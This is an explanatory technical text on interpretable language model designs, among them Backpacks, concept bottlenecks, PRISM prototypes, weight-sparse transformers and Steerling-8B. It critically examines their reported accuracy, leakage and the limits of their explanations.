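Other results in the same paper suggest that a simple language model would not be among the best. When Semenova and colleagues fitted increasingly complex models to 52 tabular datasets, the lowest error soon stopped falling, but language models keep improving as they get larger. Ordinary GPT models trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages had a perplexity of 21.5 with 124 million parameters and 15.2 with 1.6 billion. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. If models many times larger still do clearly better, a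 model that fits on a page won't be among the near-best at predicting text in general.

Next-word prediction is noisy, as the five continuations of "a little" show, although Rudin counts language among the problems with little noise. Noise limits how well any model can do, but the falling perplexity shows that models of this size are still short of that limit. Accuracy may level off much sooner on a narrow task, such as sorting complaints into three groups. The Rashomon argument therefore gives some reason to look for simple models of narrow tasks and for readable structure inside large networks, but little reason to expect a simple general language model.

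### Backpack models and their sense vectors

Hewitt and colleagues proposed the Backpack language model in 2023. As the 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues explains, an ordinary transformer blends a word's meaning and its context into one hidden state, while a Backpack keeps them apart. Every vocabulary item has several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, which are the same in every text. The network uses the context only to choose a non-negative weight for each one. The final hidden state is the weighted sum

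Σ weightᵢ × sense vectorᵢ,

and the output table turns it into logits. Each sense of each earlier word therefore adds a definite amount to the logit of every candidate token.

Suppose "bad" has two senses, one contributing −3 to the logit of "recommended" and the other contributing 2. In most reviews the weights on these senses are 0.9 and 0.1, so "bad" contributes −2.5. After "not", the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, and "bad" contributes 1. Like ProtoPNet's scores, these contributions are exact and need no baseline. But they don't show that "bad" adds to the logit because "not" changed the weights. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed also don't show what determined the attention weights.

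Developers can also edit a sense vector to change a word's effect wherever that sense is active. Later work used such edits to correct specific behaviours without retraining the rest of the model. The survey warns that a sum of fixed vectors may be too limited when word meanings interact in more complicated ways.

### Concept bottlenecks for classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turned existing language models into concept bottlenecks without asking people to label any concepts. For classification, they proceeded as follows:

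1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that are typical of each label. For restaurant and shop reviews on Yelp, this gave 248 concepts, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. Use a separate model to turn each training text and each concept into a vector, and score how well they match.
3. Correct the scores. Set a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's true one.
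4. Train a language model, followed by a layer with one unit per concept, to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Train a weighted sum, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, to predict the label from the concept units.

The table compares the results with an ordinary version of the same underlying network, RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Black box | Bottleneck | Bottleneck without the label-based correction |
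|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 labels | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| News stories, 4 labels | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 labels | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The bottleneck matches the black box only with the correction in step 3, and that correction introduces leakage into the training data. Suppose a positive review calls a restaurant "pricey but worth it". The text matches "overpriced", but the correction sets the score to zero because the review is positive. The "overpriced" unit then learns to activate for overpricing only in negative reviews. Its value carries information about the overall verdict that its name doesn't indicate, much as the species-wide labels did for birds.

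An experiment with the same unit is consistent with this concern. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. In 79% of these reviews, according to a separate classifier, the reviewer said that something cost too much. In the other 21%, the unit may have been responding to a different complaint, or the classifier may have been wrong. People also rated how well each concept name matched the texts that most activated its unit, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. The rating covers only those texts, which the name is most likely to fit.

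### Concept bottlenecks for writing text

For generation, Sun and colleagues put a concept layer and an unnamed layer side by side on top of Llama 3 8B. Both feed the weight matrix that produces the token logits. Since the model could bypass the concepts by using the unnamed layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from that layer, and trained the layer to make those predictions uninformative. This removes concept information that a linear classifier can detect, but nonlinear traces could remain.

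The concepts were the labels of each dataset. A model trained on news had four: world, sport, business and technology. To test whether the units control the output, the researchers set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate text, and used another classifier to identify the topic. The topic was the intended one 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training against leakage. For the 14 encyclopedia topics, it was 76% with that training and 21% without it.

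The researchers say that the quality of the text didn't suffer. They measured it by how surprising the original Llama 3 8B found each model's output, as a perplexity:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News stories | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 41.5 | 37.6 |

They argue that such differences are small because garbled text can reach a perplexity of about 500. Still, the bottleneck did worse on three of the four datasets, with nearly twice the perplexity on Yelp reviews.

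With four named concepts, a reader can see how much "sport" raised the logit of "goal", but the choice between "goal" and "match" depends largely on the unnamed layer. The steering test shows that forcing the concept units to extreme values can change the topic, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute when the model generates text normally.

### Adding a concept layer to an existing model

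In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) tried to make a trained model interpretable without replacing it. They used a small six-layer network that turns sentences into vectors and has hidden states of 384 numbers. Their method picks 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories and runs each one's name or description through the first layers to get a concept vector. Between two layers, it measures how closely a sentence's hidden state matches each concept vector, rebuilds the hidden state from these 100 scores alone, and passes it on. A short training phase adapts the later layers to the loss of information.

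The network classifies text but doesn't write it. With one such layer and general-purpose concepts, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8% on news, fell from 90.8% to 90.4% on Yelp reviews and barely changed on encyclopedia entries. The original and modified models gave the same label to 94% to 99% of texts. Bidusa and Markovitch trained a new classifier for each model to get these figures. When they kept the original model's classifier instead, accuracy on Yelp fell to 87.7%.

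The names of the scores have less to do with the predictions than the design suggests. Rebuilding the hidden state keeps only the part that lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors, so any other vectors that span the same space would give the same rebuilt state. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4, 5) and two concepts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their scores are 3 and 4, and the rebuilt state is (3, 4, 0). Replacing the second concept with one whose vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the scores to 3 and 5, but the rebuilt state is still (3, 4, 0). The later layers receive the same input and give the same answer, while the reader gets a different explanation.

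The scores correctly measure how similar the network's representation of the sentence is to its representation of each concept. Good accuracy shows that 100 well-chosen directions preserve enough information for these tasks, but it isn't evidence that the later layers use the "politics" score as information about politics.

### PRISM's prototypes

The model family of Ley and colleagues is called PRISM. It keeps an ordinary transformer up to the last hidden state and changes only the final step:

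1. Compare the hidden state *z* with every prototype *p*, using the cosine similarity.
2. Keep a small number of the most similar prototypes, for example 32 of 16,384, with their similarities *a* as weights. Discard any negative similarities.
3. Add up the weighted prototypes. Whatever part of *z* they don't reproduce is the residual *r*.
4. Multiply everything by the output table *W*, which gives the logits *Wr* + Σ *aᵢWpᵢ*.

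Because *Wp* is fixed, each prototype always favours the same tokens. One favours "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio" and "Jose", and the training passages closest to it end in phrases such as "The Riverwalk in San". Others cover dates, web addresses, medical imaging and phrases like "For more information, please". A reader can see how much each active prototype added to a token's logit and look up the training passages near it. During training, one penalty draws each prototype towards a real context, and another draws each context towards a prototype.

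The table shows what this costs after 10 billion tokens of training. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Training text and size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages, 124 million | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Educational web pages, 350 million | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| Educational web pages, 760 million | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
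| Educational web pages, 1.6 billion | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Mixed web text, code and science, 1.6 billion | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The accuracy figures understate how much worse PRISM performs than the ordinary model, because some of the tests are too hard for models of this size. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, every model scored between about 50% and 54%. Perplexity is more sensitive, and PRISM's was higher in every row. On the mixed text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's results after 10 billion. The good result at 1.6 billion parameters on web pages came from a later run with different settings, so it doesn't show that the gap disappears in larger models.

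The smaller models on web pages also used up to 256 prototypes per token, too many for anyone to read. In tests on children's stories, eight active prototypes gave the most specific explanations with almost no increase in loss, but those stories are much simpler than web text.

On the stories, removing the prototypes' contribution raised the loss by 8.1, and removing the unexplained residual raised it by 0.64. The model therefore relies mostly on the prototypes, but the residual still matters, because removing it raises perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6.

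Ley and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by reversing the contributions of 86 prototypes that favoured sexual vocabulary. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, another language model's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average rating for quality stayed at 1.0. Some reduction was to be expected because they had selected the prototypes for favouring such words, but the unchanged quality shows that the edit was fairly precise.

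The nearby passages show which training contexts the network now represents in a similar way, though, as with image prototypes, these may not look similar to a person. Readers can easily mistake the passages for the cause of an output, but showing that a passage caused an output would require retraining the model without it. Ley and colleagues leave further tests of that kind to future work. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well than training with them from the start. On the stories, the measure of closeness to real contexts reached at most 0.47 with added prototypes, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with them.

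### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

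The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it, while freezing every other part at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a quotation has 12 parts and 9 connections:

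1. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. That signal raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The circuit contains the complete computation for the task, including the attention step that attribution graphs leave out. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

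A second circuit allowed a more demanding test, because the explanation of how it works predicted a mistake that nobody had seen. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give 0.02. The model should therefore treat a very long nested list as a simple one. It made this mistake when tested, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

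The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and needed about a day for each. The parts of the quotation circuit have 32 other connections that this task doesn't use, and the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A circuit therefore explains how the model does one task, but the same parts may do other things in other texts.

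*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights without first choosing a task. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models trained on code and on simple stories could be explained individually, while ordinary models had far fewer such weights.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The OpenAI researchers also found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At a fixed total size, models with fewer connections had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, wider models had smaller circuits and made better predictions. Accurate sparse models may therefore exist, as the Rashomon argument suggests, but require too much computation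 to find. The researchers say that their method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models, and that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their hidden states. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the ordinary model predicted. A sparse model used this way is a surrogate, so the tests for surrogates apply to it.

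### Other families of design

The survey by Gao and colleagues covers several more approaches:

- **B-cos language models** replace ordinary weighted sums with an operation that favours inputs pointing in the same direction as the weights. The cosine of the angle between them is raised to a power. With a power of 2, a cosine of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and one of 0.1 as only 0.01. The whole computation for one text can then be summarised as a single weighted sum of its inputs. Developers can convert an existing model by fine-tuning it.
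- **Codebook Features** rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a learned list of vectors. People have to work out afterwards what the entries mean.
- **CoCoMix** trains a model to predict features from a sparse autoencoder along with the next token, and mixes the predicted features into its hidden states.
- **Interpretable mixtures of experts** send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In MONET there are hundreds of thousands, so that each one can specialise narrowly.

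According to the survey, most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale, and sparse or modular structure doesn't guarantee clear meaning, because a rarely active feature can still respond to several unrelated things.

### Which part is readable

| Design | What people can read | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | What each sense of each earlier word adds to a token's logit | How the network chooses the weights |
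| Concept bottleneck for classification | What each named concept adds to a label | How the network scores the concepts |
| Concept bottleneck for generation | What a few named concepts add to a token's logit | The unnamed layer and the network below it |
| Concept Layer | How similar a hidden state is to each of 100 concepts | The layers before and after |
| PRISM | What each prototype adds to a token's logit, with similar training passages | The residual, and how the network computed the hidden state |
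| Weight-sparse transformer | Every connection in the circuit for a simple task | Complex behaviour, and what the same parts do elsewhere |

The position of the readable part in the model determines which steps of the computation it can explain. The attribution graph for the Dallas question included the intermediate step through Texas. A PRISM model might show that a prototype for state capitals raised the logit of "Austin", but the step from Dallas to Texas would have happened earlier, in the closed part, and studying it would still require post-hoc methods. Ley and colleagues propose putting prototypes into earlier layers for this reason.

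Contributions at the last step have an advantage over SHAP scores, because removing one while holding the others fixed changes the logit by exactly the stated amount. Their labels can still be misleading, as with the "overpriced" unit, even when the contributions are calculated accurately.

### Using a language model only to extract features

An organisation can have a language model answer factual questions about a text, then pass the answers to a sparse weighted sum or a short rule list that makes the decision. The retailer might ask whether the customer says she paid more than once, whether she asks for money back, and whether a parcel arrived late. The word-based rules would misfile "my card shows the amount two times", but a language model could answer yes to the first question, and a rule would then send the complaint to billing.

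Once the language model's answers are in a table, Rudin's evidence about structured data is relevant again. A clerk can follow the rules completely, and she can check each answer by reading the message, without knowing how the language model works. She still cannot see why the model answered yes or no.

Sun and colleagues describe an existing system of this type, Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 scores the concepts and a linear model predicts the label. They say the cost of querying GPT-4 limited the system to about 250 texts per dataset. Asking about each of 476 concepts separately for all 560,000 encyclopedia entries would take more than 266 million queries. The retailer would need only 50,000 queries to ask ten questions about each of 5,000 old complaints.

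The available accuracy figures are not a fair test of the idea, because a trained network had a large effect on them, whereas in the retailer's version the rules would use the extracted answers directly. As a comparison for their own design, Sun and colleagues combined this system with a similar one and had Llama 3 8B label 1,000 texts per dataset. The combined system was 92.7% correct on film reviews, 95.3% on Yelp reviews, 89.7% on news and 98.4% on encyclopedia entries, between 1 and 5 points below the black box. But accuracy on film reviews fell to 75.2% when they used GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa as the underlying network.

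Another reason to keep the list of questions short is that mistakes in the answers add up. If each answer is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all the answers are right for about 74% of complaints with ten questions and 91% with three.

Leakage is also possible here. A language model's guess about the right desk may influence its answers, and two yes-or-no answers are enough to encode a choice among three desks. The retailer can reduce the risk by asking each question separately, without mentioning the desks, and by accepting only yes or no instead of a probability. It can also have staff answer the same questions for a random sample of complaints and compare their answers with the model's.

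This approach suits decisions with a few possible outcomes and reasons that people can state in advance, but it can't write a reply to the customer. The retailer can measure any loss of accuracy by testing the rule list and a large network on the same labelled complaints. If the network does better, the retailer may find a question missing from the list by looking at the complaints that only the network sorts correctly.

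## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with named concepts

In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned more than 33,000 named concepts during training. It appears to be the largest test so far of a concept bottleneck that writes text. Sun and colleagues' text generators had at most 14 named concepts. Steerling-8B's software can list how much each active concept added to the logits for any passage the model writes. These contributions add up exactly, but many of them belong to concepts without names, and the list doesn't show how the network computed which concepts were present. The results below are Guide Labs' own, and most come from its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

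### Labelling the training text

People can't label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic labelling system called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents (web pages, science, mathematics, code, and questions with answers) into 44 million passages, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens.
2. Have Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tag each passage. One passage about a video game got tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This step produced 14 million different tags.
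3. Sort the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Discard the roughly 17,000 clusters that Mistral-Small rated as less coherent.
4. Have Mistral-Small name and describe each remaining cluster, and merge the near-duplicates.
5. Train a smaller network on 2.3 million labelled passages, and use it to label the 11 billion passages of the full training text.

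The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe subject matter, and about 80 describe tone.

Mistral-Small also graded the labels, from 1 to 5, by how clearly each concept was present in its passage. A 3 means "moderately present", and a 2 means a tangential connection, which the team counted as a success. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the smaller network's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, 2.94. People who graded small samples of the tags and merged concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher, so Mistral-Small doesn't seem to have overrated its own labels.

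### What people made of the labels

A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the team also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, the team listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. If "landlord" makes up 1 in 500 words in passages about tenancy law but 1 in 50,000 words overall, it is 100 times more common in those passages, so it ranks high on the list.

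Nine people saw only these lists. They wrote a name for each concept and rated whether the words formed a recognizable one. In 55% of the 303 responses they said yes, in 27% they called it borderline, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
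|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

Mistral-Small may have scored higher than the people partly because it had named each cluster using 50 to 100 tags, while they had only the word list. The low scores for the wrong names are good evidence that the Atlas names aren't arbitrary.

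However, the study tested the names against the training passages, not against Steerling-8B. A name can fit the passages well even if the network activates that concept for something else. The team says the study supports its labelling method but doesn't validate each concept.

### Training on masked text

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During training, the program picks a random masking rate, hides that share of the tokens, and adjusts the network to recover them. The text is divided into blocks of 64 tokens. For each token, the network can use everything in the same block, before and after it, and all earlier blocks. To generate text, the program starts with a block of 64 masks, runs the network, fills in the position with the most confident prediction, and repeats until the block is full.

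The team chose diffusion partly because it gives the mask a trained meaning, "no information here", which the validity condition for faithful explanations requires. Concepts also tend to spread over several words, and a model that works on a whole block can express them wherever they fit. But the concept design doesn't depend on diffusion. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) also applies it to ordinary next-token models.

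### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last hidden state, *h*, and the output table. Two small networks read *h* and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. One covers the 33,732 known concepts from Atlas. The other covers 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and can come to represent whatever training finds useful. Each concept also has a learned vector. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up, and it calls whatever is left of *h* the residual:

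*h* = known part + unknown part + residual.

The logit of a token is *h* multiplied by that token's row *w* of the output table, so it splits in the same way:

logit = Σ activationᵢ × (vectorᵢ · *w*) + residual · *w*,

where the sum runs over both kinds of concept. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

Suppose the model is answering one of the retailer's customers, hidden states have only two numbers, and *h* is (2.3, 0.9). The row for "refund" is (1, 2), so its logit is 4.1.

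| Part | Vector | Contribution to "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "billing disputes" | 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Known concept "polite tone" | 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| Total | (2.3, 0.9) | 4.1 |

If an analyst sets "billing disputes" to zero and leaves the other parts unchanged, the logit falls by exactly 1.6. The contributions meet the agreement condition exactly for this kind of change.

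But the sum would be exact for any choice of concepts. Suppose the only known concept were "volcanoes", with an activation of 0.5 and the vector (0, −1). It would contribute −1.0, the unknown concept would still contribute 1.5, and the residual's contribution would rise to 3.6. The total is again 4.1. Any language model's hidden states could be split this way, using any list of vectors. By the published equations, the three parts of Steerling-8B's hidden state also add back up to *h*, so unless someone changes one of them, the model's output is the same as it would be without the module. The contributions are informative only if training has made the activations match the concepts' names and made the known concepts account for much of the total.

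### What each loss prevents

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- **The language-modelling loss** penalises wrong guesses for the masked tokens, which keeps the model useful.
- **The concept loss** ties the known activations to the Atlas labels, so that "billing disputes" doesn't come to mean something else. The labels apply to whole passages, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.
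- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown part to match whatever the correct known concepts leave out of *h*. Without it, the residual could do most of the work.
- **The independence loss** discourages the unknown part from repeating information in the known part. It detects only linear overlap.

The program also drops the residual at random during training, so the model can't rely on it too much. To limit leakage, it builds the known part from the Atlas labels instead of the model's own activations, every time at first and half the time later. It phases this out in the last stage of training because users' texts come without labels. From then on, the language-modelling loss can again push extra information into an activation such as "billing disputes". None of the team's four interpretability measures tests for such leakage directly.

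One of those measures is the concept loss, which ended at 0.002. This low value isn't strong evidence that the model predicts the concepts well. In the team's tests, the labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage, so the right answer is nearly always "absent". A model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

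Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, gives a more informative figure. When one text contains a concept and another doesn't, the model scores the first higher for that concept 96.2% of the time. This is much better than chance, but most concepts are rare. If the figure held for a concept found in one passage out of 4,000, about 150 other passages would still score higher, on average, than the one that contains it.

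### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs first trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 320 processors about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares the result with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, that used 2 to 16 times more computation:

| Model | Average score on seven tests |
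|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other six average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% lower, close to the team's claim of roughly 10%. The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On a partly different set of six tests, the instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6, which is 26% lower than the 45.4 average of five comparable models.

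Some of the shortfall is unrelated to concepts. In the first stage of training, the masking rate rose to about 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. The second stage corrected much of this, raising the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4 and the score on school mathematics problems from 14.0 to 44.4. Because the seven models differ in data, computation and design, the table can't show how much the concept module lowers the scores. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the module.

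### Whether the cost grows with size

The team made that comparison by training small next-token and diffusion models, both with and without the concept module, in several sizes at each of four computing budgets. It concluded that the module adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

As computation increased, the loss fell slightly faster in the models with concepts. For next-token models, ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 15% with the concept module and 13% without it. The team suspects that this difference is partly an artefact of model size. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% at 8 billion parameters, so the disadvantage it causes shrinks as the rest of the network grows.

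The direct comparisons between ordinary and concept models span only a factor of ten in computation, although the team says its results cover three orders of magnitude. The budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for concept models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computation than the largest of these budgets and has no matching model without concepts. The better of two formulas fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Concept models therefore seem to scale fairly predictably, but this doesn't show how an ordinary model trained on the same data would have done.

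All four interpretability measures also improved with more computation in the small models, and the team concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. However, during Steerling-8B's own training, the match between concepts and their names peaked in the first third of the first stage and then declined, and the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in the final third. The second stage reduced the overlap, but instruction training raised it above its earlier level.

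### How much the named concepts carry

To measure how much of a prediction passes through the concept module, the team adds the absolute values of the known and unknown contributions and divides by the same sum with the residual included. In the "refund" example, this gives (1.8 + 1.5) / 4.1, or 80%. Steerling-8B scored 85% after the first stage of training, 88% after the second and 89% after instruction training.

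These figures combine the known and unknown concepts, so they don't measure how much the named ones contribute. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the known part leaves out, so the total could be high even if the named concepts contributed little. People have to inspect an unknown concept after training to learn what it means, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

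Ignoring the signs can also hide the importance of the residual. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the measure gives 91%, although the net result equals the residual's contribution.

According to Guide Labs' announcement, removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual seems to matter more during training. The version that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual, but in later trials with models of about 1 billion parameters, leaving it out reduced performance enough that the team kept it. A more useful test would remove the unknown concepts as well and measure how well the model can write with only the named ones.

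The team also checked whether the known concepts match their names inside the model. For a sample of concepts, it listed the tokens whose logits each concept's vector raises most and had Mistral-Small rate how well they fit the name. The average after the second stage was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a good match with minor exceptions. The test doesn't measure whether each concept becomes active in the right texts.

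Even a perfect name wouldn't explain why "billing disputes" had an activation of 0.8, because the layers that computed it are as opaque as those in other concept bottlenecks. The team accepts this limitation. It defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about an output and doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Which words in the prompt mattered

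The concept contributions don't show which words of a prompt led to an output. Finding those words in Steerling-8B still requires integrated gradients, which here averages gradients along a straight line from the mask's vector to the word's vector. Only the two ends of this line occurred in training, although the team argues that the states along it did too. The training texts contained either "refund" or a mask, never a vector 40% of the way from one to the other.

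How much this gap matters depends on how the program moves along the line. If it moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place, the points in between don't matter, because with enough of them the score equals the logit with the word minus the logit with the mask. But the program could measure that difference directly with one extra run per word.

The usual form of the method moves all the words together, and the division of credit then depends on the points in between. Let *a* and *b* stand for "charged" and "twice", each rising from 0 for a mask to 1 for the word. If the logit is *a* × *b*, each word gets 0.5. If it is *a*² × *b*, "charged" gets 0.67 and "twice" gets 0.33. Yet the two formulas give the same logit for every combination of masked and unmasked words, and so for any text of the kind used in training.

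*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines input attribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces a word. None of its four interpretability measures tests whether the attribution scores predict that change. In the film-review tests by Madsen and colleagues, masking one word at a time worked better than integrated gradients.

### Finding similar training texts

Steerling-8B's software can also retrieve training passages that resemble an output. The announcement describes these as the data that "drove the output", but the technical report says that the method finds similar passages and does not identify causes.

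The technical report also requires the similarity used in this kind of retrieval to come from the model's own representation of the text. The software only partly meets this requirement. A different network produced the stored vectors for the 11 billion training passages, so a third network has to convert Steerling-8B's hidden states into a form that can be compared with them.

### Steering

Users can also try to make the model write about a chosen concept. The program scales the concept's vector and adds it to the hidden states of masked tokens at every layer from a chosen point onwards. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, says that such interventions have "predictable effects" because every logit is an explicit function of the concept activations. This is true only of changes made in the concept module itself, such as setting an activation to zero, and only for the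 logits computed in that step. When the program adds the vector earlier, the remaining layers transform it before it reaches the module, so users can't predict the result from the logit equation.

After the first stage of training, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the program added their own vectors. The team thought this was because the model had never encountered such additions, so they included them in the second stage and rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for choosing words typical of it.

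Another language model graded the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and how well they read. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either grade is low:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
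| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, describing the concept in the prompt worked better than steering. Steering in the second stage only matched that earlier prompting result, and the comparison doesn't include prompting the improved model. The improvement also weakens Nguyen's claim that steering follows directly from the model's linear design, since the design stayed the same and the improvement came from training.

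In a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, Nguyen found that steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered the writing quality score from 1.63 to 1.37. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding directions that they extract after training. In Steerling-8B, the directions are already part of the model and have names, so users don't have to search for them.

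### The team's own caveats, and outside checks

Guide Labs calls its design choices "first instantiations". The model's concepts mostly describe topics, and Guide Labs fixed the list before training. The labels apply to passages rather than single words. The team hopes later versions will let users add and check concepts. It also hopes to use concepts in the training that rewards good answers.

The team also claims that a fixed list of concepts reduces the problem of equally good models having different explanations. Explanations for every model trained this way would use the same terms, but the contribution of "billing disputes" to the same answer could still differ greatly between two training runs. The team acknowledges that the parameters would differ from run to run. Comparing two such runs would show how stable the explanations are.

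No independent evaluation or detailed outside criticism of Steerling-8B seems to have appeared by early October 2026, more than seven months after its release. Guide Labs has published the model's parameters, so other researchers could measure the share carried by named concepts, test the activations for leakage, and compare the word scores with the effects of masking.
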